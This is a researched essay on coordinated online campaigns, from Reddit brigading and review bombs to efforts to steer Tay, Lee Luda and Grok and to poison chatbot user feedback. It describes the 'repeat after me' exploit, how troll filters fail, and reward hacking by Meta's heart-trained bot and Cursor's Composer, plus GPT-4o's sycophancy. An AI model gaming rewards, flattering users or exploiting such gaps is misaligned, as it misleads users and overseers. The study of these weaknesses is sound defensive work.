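Brigading is when members of one online community go together to another to vote or comment. It leaves better evidence of coordination than a review bomb does, because it often starts with a public link. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) examined 137,113 links, posted between January 2014 and April 2017, from one Reddit forum to a discussion in another.

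The researchers compared each linked discussion with a similar one in the same forum that had no such link. From the 12 hours before the link to the 12 hours after it, comments by members of the linking community increased 8.8-fold on average in the linked discussions and 1.6-fold in the others. The researchers counted a link as mobilising people if the increase was larger than 1.6-fold. Only 16 per cent of the links met this threshold, so linking to a discussion usually did not mobilise a like-minded community to comment on it.

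Software then sorted the successful links by tone and labelled 1,809 hostile. It had classified about 80 per cent of test posts correctly, so that number is approximate. Fewer than 1 per cent of communities started 74 per cent of the hostile mobilisations, and fewer than 0.1 per cent started 38 per cent. Communication is easy for every forum on Reddit, but very few regularly use it to attack others.

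The people who posted the links were more active in their communities than comparable members, while those who followed the links were less active. The followers had made only 17 per cent of their recent comments in their home community, against 30 per cent for similar members who stayed out. This fits the division of labour among the fan clubs, in which a committed few organise and a larger, less committed group does the easy tasks. But Reddit does not reveal who votes on what, so Kumar and colleagues could count only comments, not how many people followed a link and downvoted without commenting.

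In the month after a raid, the attackers commented more in the community they had raided and its own members commented less, which the researchers call "colonization". Members were more likely to stay active where they had answered the attackers directly and angrily. Loyal members may be both more willing to argue and less likely to leave, so this does not prove that fighting back keeps members active.

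*Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018), which used a different method, found that 77.2 per cent of conflicts between communities were mutual, though often stronger on one side. Counter-bombing like that after *The Last of Us Part II* may therefore be fairly common where people can see who is attacking them.

The evidence is less direct on 4chan, where nobody needs an account and threads soon disappear. Its rules forbid explicit calls for raids, so users of its politics board, /pol/, posted a link to a target with the words "you know what to do". Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, looked for signs of these raids in the comments on 19,568 YouTube videos that /pol/ users had linked to. For 14 per cent of the videos, commenting peaked while the /pol/ thread was still active. The more closely the YouTube comments matched the thread in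 time, the more hate words they contained, and the more often the same accounts commented on several videos.

A news event could produce some of this by drawing people to the video and the forum at once. It would less easily explain why the same accounts kept returning, so raids are the more likely explanation for at least part of the pattern. Hine and colleagues do not claim they can identify individual raids. They also saw raiders share sock puppet accounts in the threads, so one attack can combine real volunteers with false identities.

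One of these campaigns targeted machine learning. In September 2016 Google announced software to detect abusive comments, and on 22 September a poster in a /pol/ thread proposed poisoning it by writing "Google" and "Skype" in place of racist and antisemitic slurs. If enough people had done this, the software would have either missed the abuse or flagged company names. The instruction was simple and reached everybody at once, and that day the word "Google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its usual rate.

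By 26 September the burst was over. Hine and colleagues also searched a 1 per cent sample of public tweets for the campaign's hashtags. On the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in five tweets out of 3 million, which implies about 500 on the whole of Twitter. Some people may have swapped the words without using a hashtag, so this figure may understate the campaign, but the true number would have to be many times larger for the campaign to have mattered. The press coverage was out of proportion to what the group achieved. Its members found each other and agreed on a plan within hours, but they could not keep the campaign going for a week.

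### What one early vote can do

A short campaign could have a lasting effect if its ratings influence people who arrive later. *Social influence bias*, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, published in *Science* in August 2013, tested this with a randomised experiment on a news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers gave some new comments a single fake vote as soon as they appeared and left the others alone. Of the 101,281 comments in the experiment, 4,049 got a fake upvote and 1,942 a fake downvote, according to Observatório da Imprensa. Because the votes were assigned at random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the fake vote and not from the quality of the comments.

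The first person to read a comment with a fake upvote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up too, and such comments ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because they attracted both more downvotes and more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an injustice, and the two roughly cancelled out. In the 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor explains that the proportion of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion rather than from a more favourable set of people voting.

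According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the study, asked whether the site's users might just be unusually positive.

An experiment on Reddit suggests that the asymmetry is not universal. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) used a program to randomly give 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments an upvote, a downvote or, for about a third of each, no vote as a control. They checked the scores four days later. A single upvote raised the final score of posts by 11 per cent on average. A single downvote lowered the score of posts by 5 per cent and of comments by 37 per cent, with no sign that other users made up for it. A few very popular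 items dominate these averages, so the directions of the effects are more reliable than the exact percentages.

The sites' designs probably explain much of the difference. Reddit ranks comments by score, so a downvote pushes a comment down the page, where fewer people see it and can counter the downvote. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used did not rank comments by score, so unfairly rated comments stayed in view. An early vote can therefore influence both what readers think of a comment and whether they see it.

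Both experiments used isolated votes rather than campaigns, and comments that take seconds to read. On Amazon, the early advantage disappeared because buyers used the product and found out for themselves how good it was. *The Last of Us Part II* attracted so much attention that thousands of people came to oppose its low score. The effect of a short campaign is most likely to last after its members leave if the campaign attracts little attention and later raters have little evidence of their own.

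### How the review sites responded

In February 2019, the film-review site Rotten Tomatoes stopped accepting audience comments on unreleased films. Hostile users were flooding the page for *Captain Marvel* before anyone could have seen it. That May, the site began marking ratings from people who had bought tickets through its sister company, Fandango, and basing its main audience score on those ratings. The change raises *k*, the cost of taking part, because a campaigner who doesn't want to see the film must now buy a ticket to affect the main score. The score also leaves out honest viewers who bought their tickets elsewhere.

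Valve, which owns Steam, decided to leave off-topic review bombs on the page but drop them from the score, as Game Developer's *Steam user reviews will no longer count 'off-topic review bombs'* reported on 15 March 2019. According to Valve's announcement, quoted at length in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, a program watches every game for unusual review activity and alerts a team of employees, who work out the cause. If they decide that the reviews have nothing to do with the game, they mark the period and exclude every review in it from the score.

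Under this procedure, Valve's staff look at what the reviews are about and don't need to find out whether anyone coordinated them. The company takes a broad view of what is relevant. Its guide for developers, Steamworks' *User Reviews*, treats complaints about a company's business practices as valid feedback. An organised protest against a game's pricing should therefore count, while a spontaneous outburst about a developer's politics might not. When Valve ran the program over Steam's whole history, it found that only a few of the unusual periods were off-topic bombs.

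Excluding a whole period is crude. GamingOnLinux's *Valve making steps to address off-topic review bombs on Steam* (2019) pointed out that honest reviews written during a bomb also stop counting towards the score. Users can change a setting to see the score with all reviews included. Employees also have to make the final decision, and software is not yet a good substitute. Ribeiro's best detector scored 0.67 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real incidents caught, where 1 is perfect. If the two shares were equal, about a third of its alarms would be false and it would miss about a third of the bombs.

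Steam also counts only reviews from people who bought the game there towards its score, although anyone who has played it on Steam may review it, including people who got it free. Valve tells developers in its guide that surges subside within a few days and that it has seen no correlation between review bombs and purchases. Valve has an obvious interest in calming developers, and it gives no figures. Still, its observation is compatible with the 16 per cent effect on Amazon, because shoppers can see a review bomb happening and discount it, whereas a paid five-star review works only if they don't know it was paid for.

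In July 2020, Metacritic began blocking user reviews for the first 36 hours after a game's release to give people time to play, according to GameSpot's *Metacritic Will Delay User Reviews For Games*. GamesIndustry.biz's *Metacritic now delays user reviews* (2020) reported that the company denied the row over *The Last of Us Part II* had prompted the change. A delay would probably have made little difference to that game's reviews. Only about a fifth of the English reviews arrived in the first two days, the wave of negative reviews continued for several more, and anyone determined to give the game a zero could have waited until the second evening. Metacritic still did not ask reviewers to prove they owned the game.

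Cantone and colleagues think that suppressing reviews can backfire, because users may take it as proof that the site is biased. They propose instead that experienced users act as a kind of jury. The site would assign them reviews to judge, and their verdicts would determine how much each review counted. Because jurors could not choose what they judged, a faction could not send its members to approve its own reviews. The researchers did not test the idea, and a faction with enough experienced users could still influence the verdicts.

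A change Valve made to Steam in August 2025 for another reason also affects campaigns. GamingOnLinux's *Valve announce language-specific user review scores for Steam games* (2025) reports that Steam now shows users a score calculated only from reviews in their own language, if there are enough of them. Valve's examples of why this was needed, according to heise online's *Steam differentiates between user reviews by language*, were bad translations and cultural differences. The change should also prevent a campaign in one language from lowering the score that speakers of other languages see. But each score now rests on fewer reviews, so a small group has more influence over it, as Hamilton's small portion of a large district would have in a smaller one. If a game has 100,000 reviews, 2,000 of them in Polish, a thousand angry Polish speakers would barely have moved the old score, but they can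 now supply a third of the reviews behind the score shown to other Polish speakers.

### What changes when nobody can see the score

Like these ratings, chatbot feedback is open to almost anyone who creates an account, and it comes only from people who choose to give it. A determined group can therefore make up a far larger share of the raters than of the users.

Chatbot feedback usually has no public score. Exceptions include app-store ratings, which users attacked with one-star reviews of ChatGPT in 2026, and the public votes that rank AI models. People who review-bombed *The Last of Us Part II* could watch its average fall and show it to others, but a campaign against a chatbot would not offer its members that reward. The /pol/ users who tried to poison Google's software gave up within days, even though they could at least see each other's posts.

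Hiding the score also prevents herding, because later raters can't copy votes they don't see. Glenski and Weninger cite a comparison of two rating sites by Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman. Opinions followed regular patterns on the site that hid earlier ratings until the user had voted, but ended up either neutral or at an extreme on the site that showed them. A planted thumbs-up therefore can't lead other users to copy it, as it did on the news site, although it may still influence the model more widely if training generalises from it.

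However, hiding scores also prevents the corrections that limited the damage elsewhere. The anti-bombers came because they saw a score they thought unfair, and readers of the news site voted up comments that somebody had unfairly voted down. Nobody can do this for a chatbot's answers, so the company's own staff would have to notice the campaign. Valve's employees can read a review and judge what it is about, but the chatbot company's staff would often have only a thumbs-down with no reason given.

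## What happened when groups set out to steer Tay and later chatbots?

The best-known attempt to corrupt a chatbot targeted Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote like an American teenager. Within hours it was posting that Hitler was right, and Microsoft took it offline around midnight. The attempt involved /pol/, the 4chan board whose users tried and failed to poison Google's abuse filter that September.

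There is decent evidence that some people acted together to steer Tay, but surprisingly little that Tay learned anything from them. People still cite Tay as proof that a crowd can teach an AI system to be hateful, which would require both coordination and learning.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft designed Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, the company built it from public data and material by staff including improvisational comedians. Tay's web page, as copied by a Product Hunt user, said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so the experience could become more personal. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Microsoft also said it might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service.

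These plans describe a profile that affects one user's chats and improvements that reach everyone later. Neither implies that one person's messages would immediately change what Tay wrote to the next person, although many people understood the slogan that way.

Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 am. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* reports that somebody told /pol/ about the bot around 2 pm Eastern time, in a thread that drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of what users had got Tay to write. For almost six hours they baited it more or less at random. Then a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", which let anyone make Tay post whatever they typed next. Five minutes later, someone had posted instructions and a worked example on /pol/.

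Microsoft's staff tried to keep up by deleting the worst tweets, including a call for genocide. Some users also tried persistently to get Tay to support Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for harassing women in the video game industry. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that Tay then began answering questions about Gamergate with a couple of nearly identical condemnations, which suggests that somebody at Microsoft had written them. Tay signed off just after midnight. It had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), or about a hundred a minute.

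Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. In one statement on the Thursday, the company called Tay a machine learning project and attributed its inappropriate responses to the kinds of interactions people were having with it "as it learns". The same day, a spokesperson told eWEEK that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's commenting skills. On Friday Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this one. He did not explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld pointed out.

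### How coordinated was the attack?

The /pol/ threads are evidence of coordination. People recruited others in public, compared results and passed on a method that worked. The obstacles to concert that Madison described hardly hindered people who were anonymous and showed no sign of shame.

But the attack required very little concert. One person using "repeat after me" could produce a tweet as vile as a thousand people could, whereas a group that wants to outvote other raters needs enough members doing the same thing. The board spread the trick and increased the number of offensive tweets, but a user didn't need its help to produce one.

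Scattered individuals could also have copied each other without visiting 4chan, because Tay's replies on Twitter were public and anyone who saw a prompt succeed could try the same words. The thread was also small compared with Tay's traffic. If each of the thread's 315 replies came from a different person, and each person drew 20 tweets from Tay, they would account for 6,300 tweets, less than 7 per cent of the total. The real number might be well above or below that, because many people read a thread without posting and others post several times. Either way, a few dozen screenshots were enough to make headlines, so the participants did not need to prompt much of what Tay wrote.

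Lee's phrase is therefore fair if "coordinated" means that some of the attackers shared instructions. There is no evidence that they planned the attack before the launch, or that most of the people who baited Tay belonged to one group. Microsoft's records could have shown whether use of the command jumped after the instructions appeared on /pol/, and how many accounts were involved, but Lee's statement gives no figures. Microsoft also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a coordinated attack sounds less embarrassing than a bot that will repeat anything on request.

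Tay also suited an impatient crowd, because a user could see the result of an insult in seconds and post a screenshot for the others to admire. People who joined the campaign against Google's filter got no such reward.

### Echoing, context and lasting learning

Users can change what a chatbot writes in several ways, and most accounts of Tay run them together.

The simplest case is echoing, where the program repeats the user's own words. The result may look dreadful in a screenshot, but it doesn't affect what anyone else receives.

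A chatbot's replies can also depend on its context, the text it processes before replying. This includes the conversation so far and, in some systems, other people's posts, search results or stored notes about the user. Hostile text in the context can change a reply a great deal, but it doesn't change the model, and the effect ends once the text is no longer there.

Lasting learning changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. An older bot might instead save users' phrases and reuse them with everyone, which has much the same effect. In both cases, people who never saw the hostile messages also get different answers. Only this kind of change would be capture of training. One way to check for it is to ask the same question before and after the campaign, from a new account with no history and no web search, and compare the answers.

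Tay's echoing is well documented. The Verge searched the bot's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, argued in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that the repeat command was a fixed rule left over from ALICE, a free chatbot library, or something similar. ALICE's rule files contain entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this", but when Thomas tried the public version of ALICE, only "repeat this" made it echo him. "Repeat after me" produced three dots. The link to ALICE is therefore a guess, but his main point, that obeying such a command requires no learning, doesn't depend on it. The security blog flyingpenguin calls Tay "backdoored, not turned" in *Repeat After Me*, a post that takes the same view.

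Context probably explains many of the other tweets. CNNMoney reported that some users found ways to trick Tay into agreeing with hateful remarks. Tay also contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it called feminism a cult and a cancer and wrote "i love feminism now", and it both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, without anyone asking it to repeat those phrases. A bot that follows each user's lead would behave this way, and so might one that had absorbed phrases from everybody, but one that had absorbed the views of a single campaign should have been more consistent.

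The usual evidence for lasting learning is a reply Tay gave in an otherwise unremarkable conversation. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge took this as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. But Tay could have assembled that sentence from the public data Microsoft used before launch. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models before November 2022 repeatedly produced antisemitic and other hateful text. An offensive reply that nobody prompted is therefore weak evidence that users taught the chatbot to say it.

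Security researchers have often assumed that users did poison Tay's training data. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, used Tay to show that such poisoning was more than an academic exercise. The entry on Tay in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states (as copied by PromptRiskDB) that attackers used the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset, and that Tay then used the abusive language unprompted with innocent users. Know Your Meme makes a similar claim but gives no example of a phrase that one user planted and Tay later used with someone else, which would settle the matter. PCWorld was more careful at the time, writing only that many people believed Tay would learn the phrases it repeated.

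The best evidence that Tay learned is Microsoft's own first statement, but the phrase "as it learns" could describe any of these mechanisms. Tay certainly echoed users and very likely responded to context, while lasting learning is possible but undocumented. Whatever Tay may have learned, its public effect lasted less than a day. Microsoft switched the account back on by mistake on 30 March, and it sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, but most of them repeated a message telling users they were too fast, so they don't show what the bot had retained.

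Tay's Chinese predecessor, XiaoIce, had some 40 million users and no comparable scandal. Microsoft had expected Tay to improve through contact with a similarly large group. The number of users did nothing to protect Tay, because it answered each of them separately and never weighed their views against each other. The majority therefore had no way to outvote a faction, as Madison's argument requires.

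### When users' messages become context

Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The company withdrew it about three weeks later, in January 2021, after Luda had made hateful remarks about lesbians and other groups. Users of online forums had organised openly to some extent, swapping tips for drawing Luda into sexual conversations. But Luda picked its replies from real messages that Scatter Lab had taken from another of its apps before the launch. The forum users could influence which message Luda picked, but they had not written the messages, and there is no good evidence that they changed the model. The hateful remarks are better explained by the content of the stored messages and the conversations that prompted Luda to use them.

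Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more complicated case. It answers publicly on X (formerly Twitter) when users mention it in a post. In June 2025 Musk was annoyed with some of its answers, including a claim that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Good Morning America reported that he asked X's users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Social Media Today counted more than 100,000 responses. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), they included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories.

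Musk's followers did not have to overcome the difficulty of concert, because he chose the subject, the place and the time, and they only had to reply. But they could not decide what would happen to their suggestions. Musk said that xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. It is unclear whether xAI trained on any of the replies. If it did, the followers would have influenced Grok with the owner's permission, which is a different danger from an organised minority outvoting other users without the company's knowledge.

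On 8 July, a few days after Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, the chatbot began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to an update to code upstream of the bot, not to the call for divisive facts. In an apology reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company called the update "independent of the underlying language model". It said that for 16 hours, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views.

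The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes more of xAI's account, in which the company describes running experiments, including removing parts of Grok's instructions, to find out which lines caused the trouble. One of those lines told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. Another told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging, and a third told it not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. A bot with those instructions will probably sound like an extremist when it replies to one.

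This steering worked through context and required little or no organisation. PolitiFact traced the posts of 8 July to a troll account, and Musk said afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Other users may well have joined in once they saw what Grok would write, but there is no sign that a group planned it.

This account relies heavily on xAI, which had good reason to blame old code rather than the model it was about to sell. Its explanation is plausible, because instructions can change a chatbot's tone immediately and the company tested the lines it blamed. Grok's own posts are much weaker evidence. That evening Grok posted that the offensive messages came from "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's account, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text and can easily be wrong.

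After the faulty code was gone, the incident affected Grok again through search results, without any change to the weights that xAI acknowledged. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on 15 July, asking the new version, Grok 4, for its surname could trigger a web search because it had none. The search sometimes found the viral meme about MechaHitler, and Grok gave that as its name. xAI fixed this by changing the instructions again. A group could cause the same problem on purpose by filling the web with pages for a chatbot to find, much as Reddit users did with Google when they linked Donald Trump's picture to the word "idiot".

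### What Meta's chatbot learned from hostile users

None of these cases shows that users changed a model's weights. In 2022 and 2023, however, Meta trained a public chatbot on its users' messages and ratings, and published the results in unusual detail. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, and OpenAI trained a 2025 update to ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's study is still useful because it measured how many users were hostile and how far their ratings could be trusted.

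Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users had to agree not to deliberately make it say offensive things. They could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as "off-topic" or "nonsensical". The bot could search the web and keep notes about the user in a long-term memory, so a conversation could affect later replies through context, but the weights changed only when Meta retrained the model. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that this would happen in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". Abuse therefore could not change the weights the same day, as it did in the popular legend about Tay, and Meta had time to inspect the data before retraining.

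The press soon reported offensive replies from Meta's chatbot. In Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, who led the company's fundamental AI research, called them painful to see. She added that participants had flagged fewer than 300 of 260,000 messages (0.11 per cent) as inappropriate. The true number of inappropriate messages was probably higher, since only a quarter of participants gave any feedback.

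Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety program flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. About a quarter of the conversations met that standard. Before the launch, Meta had attracted a small number of users through advertisements, and they were much less hostile and talked less about divisive politics than later users. After the press and social media took notice, many more people came without being recruited to argue about politics or about Facebook and its chief executive.

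Hostile users may still have rated replies honestly. Meta checked the ratings by paying crowdworkers to judge some of the same replies, with three workers for each. The workers judged 92 per cent of the replies users had liked in ordinary conversations to be good. In adversarial conversations the figure was 81 per cent, still somewhat higher than the 77 per cent for replies nobody had rated. Thumbs-down ratings for going off topic were about as reliable in both kinds of conversation. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine. A user may try to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive and still click thumbs-down when its reply makes no sense.

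That makes poisoned feedback harder to recognise from the conversation alone. A company that discarded every rating from a rude user would lose many honest ratings and could still miss a disciplined group that chatted politely but rated dishonestly.

The researchers then used the ratings to train a reward model that labelled messages good or bad. Trained on 94,428 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from the public, the model matched the crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this only to 82 per cent. A model trained on the crowdworkers' 22,928 ratings reached 88.8 per cent with about a quarter of the data, and adding the filtered public ratings brought it to 89.2 per cent. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because other crowdworkers set the standard, but the public ratings added little to those Meta had paid for.

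Some experiments on a smaller version of BlenderBot come closer to what people feared about Tay. Training it to imitate what users had written lowered the share of its replies that the reward model approved from about 83 per cent to 79. Training it on replies that the reward model had labelled good or bad raised the share to 90 per cent, but the proportion of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64 to 60 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the replies labelled good were unsafe. They corrected this by also training the model to change the subject when a conversation turned nasty. Their own safety program then classified more than 99 per cent of its replies as safe.

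The full-sized model, BlenderBot 3x, was better than its predecessor. Crowdworkers approved of 94.4 per cent of its replies in ordinary conversations, compared with 85.3 per cent before, and found fewer of them inappropriate. So the model improved after Meta changed its weights using data from a public that included a large hostile minority. But Meta used paid ratings and a safety program to decide which replies to encourage, and threw out positive examples from users who had produced unsafe messages. The result is evidence that a careful company can learn from a mixed crowd, but it doesn't show what an organised minority could do to a company that trusted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

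### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta had studied that problem separately. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a program to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Half of these users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls" of various kinds. Each test used about 200 messages, roughly ten per user, so there were far fewer users than any real service would have, and trolls made up a much larger share of them.

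With helpers alone, the program got 4 per cent of its test messages wrong. With ordinary trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, it got 31 per cent wrong. A filter that removed every false label would have cut this to 8 per cent.

The practical filters compared each label with a program's prediction. The researchers divided the labels into several parts, trained the program on all but one part, and had it predict the labels it had not seen, repeating this for each part. Removing individual labels that disagreed with the predictions reduced the error rate to 19 per cent. Filters that also looked at users did better, since one odd label may be a slip, but a user who gives eight odd labels in ten is probably a troll. The best method removed everything from users who disagreed too often, then the remaining suspicious labels from everyone else, and reduced the error rate to 12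 per cent.

Judging users by their record is suited to catching individuals who repeatedly give false ratings. It should be less effective against someone who mixes a few false ratings with honest ones on each of many accounts, or against a large group whose members each misrate a single answer. Ju and colleagues tested neither case. Their simulated "part-time" trolls sometimes told the truth but lied most of the time.

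All the filters failed against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly abusive messages, without swear words, and label every one as safe. Without any filter, the program's error rate was 21 per cent. One method left it there, and the other five raised it to between 28 and 38 per cent. Checking labels one by one caught only 12 per cent of the false ones. Removing suspicious users caught 63 per cent without discarding any honest labels, yet produced the worst program.

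Ju and colleagues think part of the reason is that nobody in the data had labelled that kind of message correctly, so once the filter removed the false labels, there were no correct ones to replace them. An organised group could create the same gap by choosing a subject that ordinary users seldom rate. A company would then need to find honest raters for that subject as well as remove the dishonest ones.

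## How do users' ratings reach the training of today's chatbots?

Meta explained in detail how it trained BlenderBot on users' ratings. The companies behind today's most popular chatbots disclose less, but their help pages, research papers and apologies describe much of how ratings change a model. A company collects ratings, may filter them, turns them into a reward signal and combines that signal with others. It then trains the model, tests it and releases it. An organised group's ratings can gain or lose influence at each step.

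### Collecting and filtering

A user who rates a chatbot's reply usually lets the company train on the whole conversation. ChatGPT users can tell OpenAI not to train on their chats, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if they then click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a similar rule for business customers. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, it doesn't train on their chats by default but may train on any they rate. A campaigner therefore gives the company a conversation as well as a rating, and can write the prompt to suit the campaign.

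Anthropic also removes the user's identity from each rating before using the rating. This protects privacy, but it could make a campaign harder to detect. In Ju and colleagues' experiments with trolls, the best filter relied on knowing which labels came from the same person. Anthropic could check for suspicious accounts before it removes the identities, or replace each identity with a code, but its help page mentions neither.

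OpenAI describes one filter, which reduces the personal information in its training data, but neither company's help page describes a check for coordinated ratings. The companies may well have one and would have good reason to keep it secret, because campaigners could use a description to evade it.

OpenAI also pays people to judge replies. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and criticise several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less flattering and less ready to agree. A campaign can't join these raters just by opening accounts, so their judgements are much harder to flood than users' clicks. It is unknown how much weight their judgements carry relative to those clicks.

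### What a heart was worth at Meta

The fullest recent account of the later steps comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. They chose the data so that a tenth of the replies had hearts, and treated the rest as negative examples.

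Under this scheme, users who stay silent count against every kind of reply equally, so they do little to offset a campaign. Suppose the chatbot gives 100,000 replies of a certain kind and 100 of them get hearts. If campaigners add another 100 hearts, that kind of reply looks twice as popular. The 99,800 replies without hearts barely offset this, because silence counts just as much against every other kind of reply.

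Han and colleagues knew that some feedback was adversarial. They also noticed that people seldom give hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals. Filtering out unsafe examples hardly helped, so they left the adversarial examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

They based the safety reward and a helpfulness reward on the judgements of expert annotators. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, varying only the weight for hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In an A/B test, which assigns users to different versions at random, the 0.1 version got 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version trained without them, and the 0.3 version got 28 per cent more.

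The 0.3 version was also more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It said "bye" about four times as often, sometimes repeatedly to users who were still typing, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. This is reward hacking, in which training makes a model better at earning reward without making its answers better.

Because only the weight differed, the experiment is good evidence that users' reactions can change a chatbot's behaviour. But each version received about a million prompts, and the version that ignored hearts got only about 1,000 hearts, compared with about 1,280 for the 0.3 version. A few hundred organised users in the test could produce that difference if they gave hearts only for a trait that one version displayed more often. If they gave hearts indiscriminately, random assignment would spread the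 hearts over all three versions.

A low weight gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose a company simply adds its signals together, so that an answer's total reward is

R = 0.7*h* + 0.3*s* + 0.1*u*

where *h*, *s* and *u* are its scores for helpfulness, safety and users' approval. (Meta's method was more complicated, and used a separate set of prompts for each reward.) If a campaign raises *u* by one point for one of two equally safe answers, that answer wins unless the other is more helpful by over a seventh of a point. Campaigners would therefore have their best chance where the other signals hardly distinguish between the answers, for example when a chatbot recommends one of two similar products.

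### A new version every five hours

Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code with AI, can turn user feedback into a new release of its model in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its Composer model on live use. Cursor turns records of users' sessions into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often after this training, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

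Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as the program that reads files. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty, until Cursor began counting those examples as failures. Filtering out bad data can therefore lead a model to learn unwanted behaviour even if every user is honest.

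The short cycle would remove one of the disadvantages campaigners face relative to fan clubs, which can check a trending list within hours. A group could try a tactic in the morning and look for a change in the evening. But Jackson and colleagues write that the signal is noisy and needs large batches to show progress, so a small group would probably see no change. Its members would also have to run coding tasks and keep or reject the results, which takes much more effort than a click.

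### The flattery of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot excessively flattering. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

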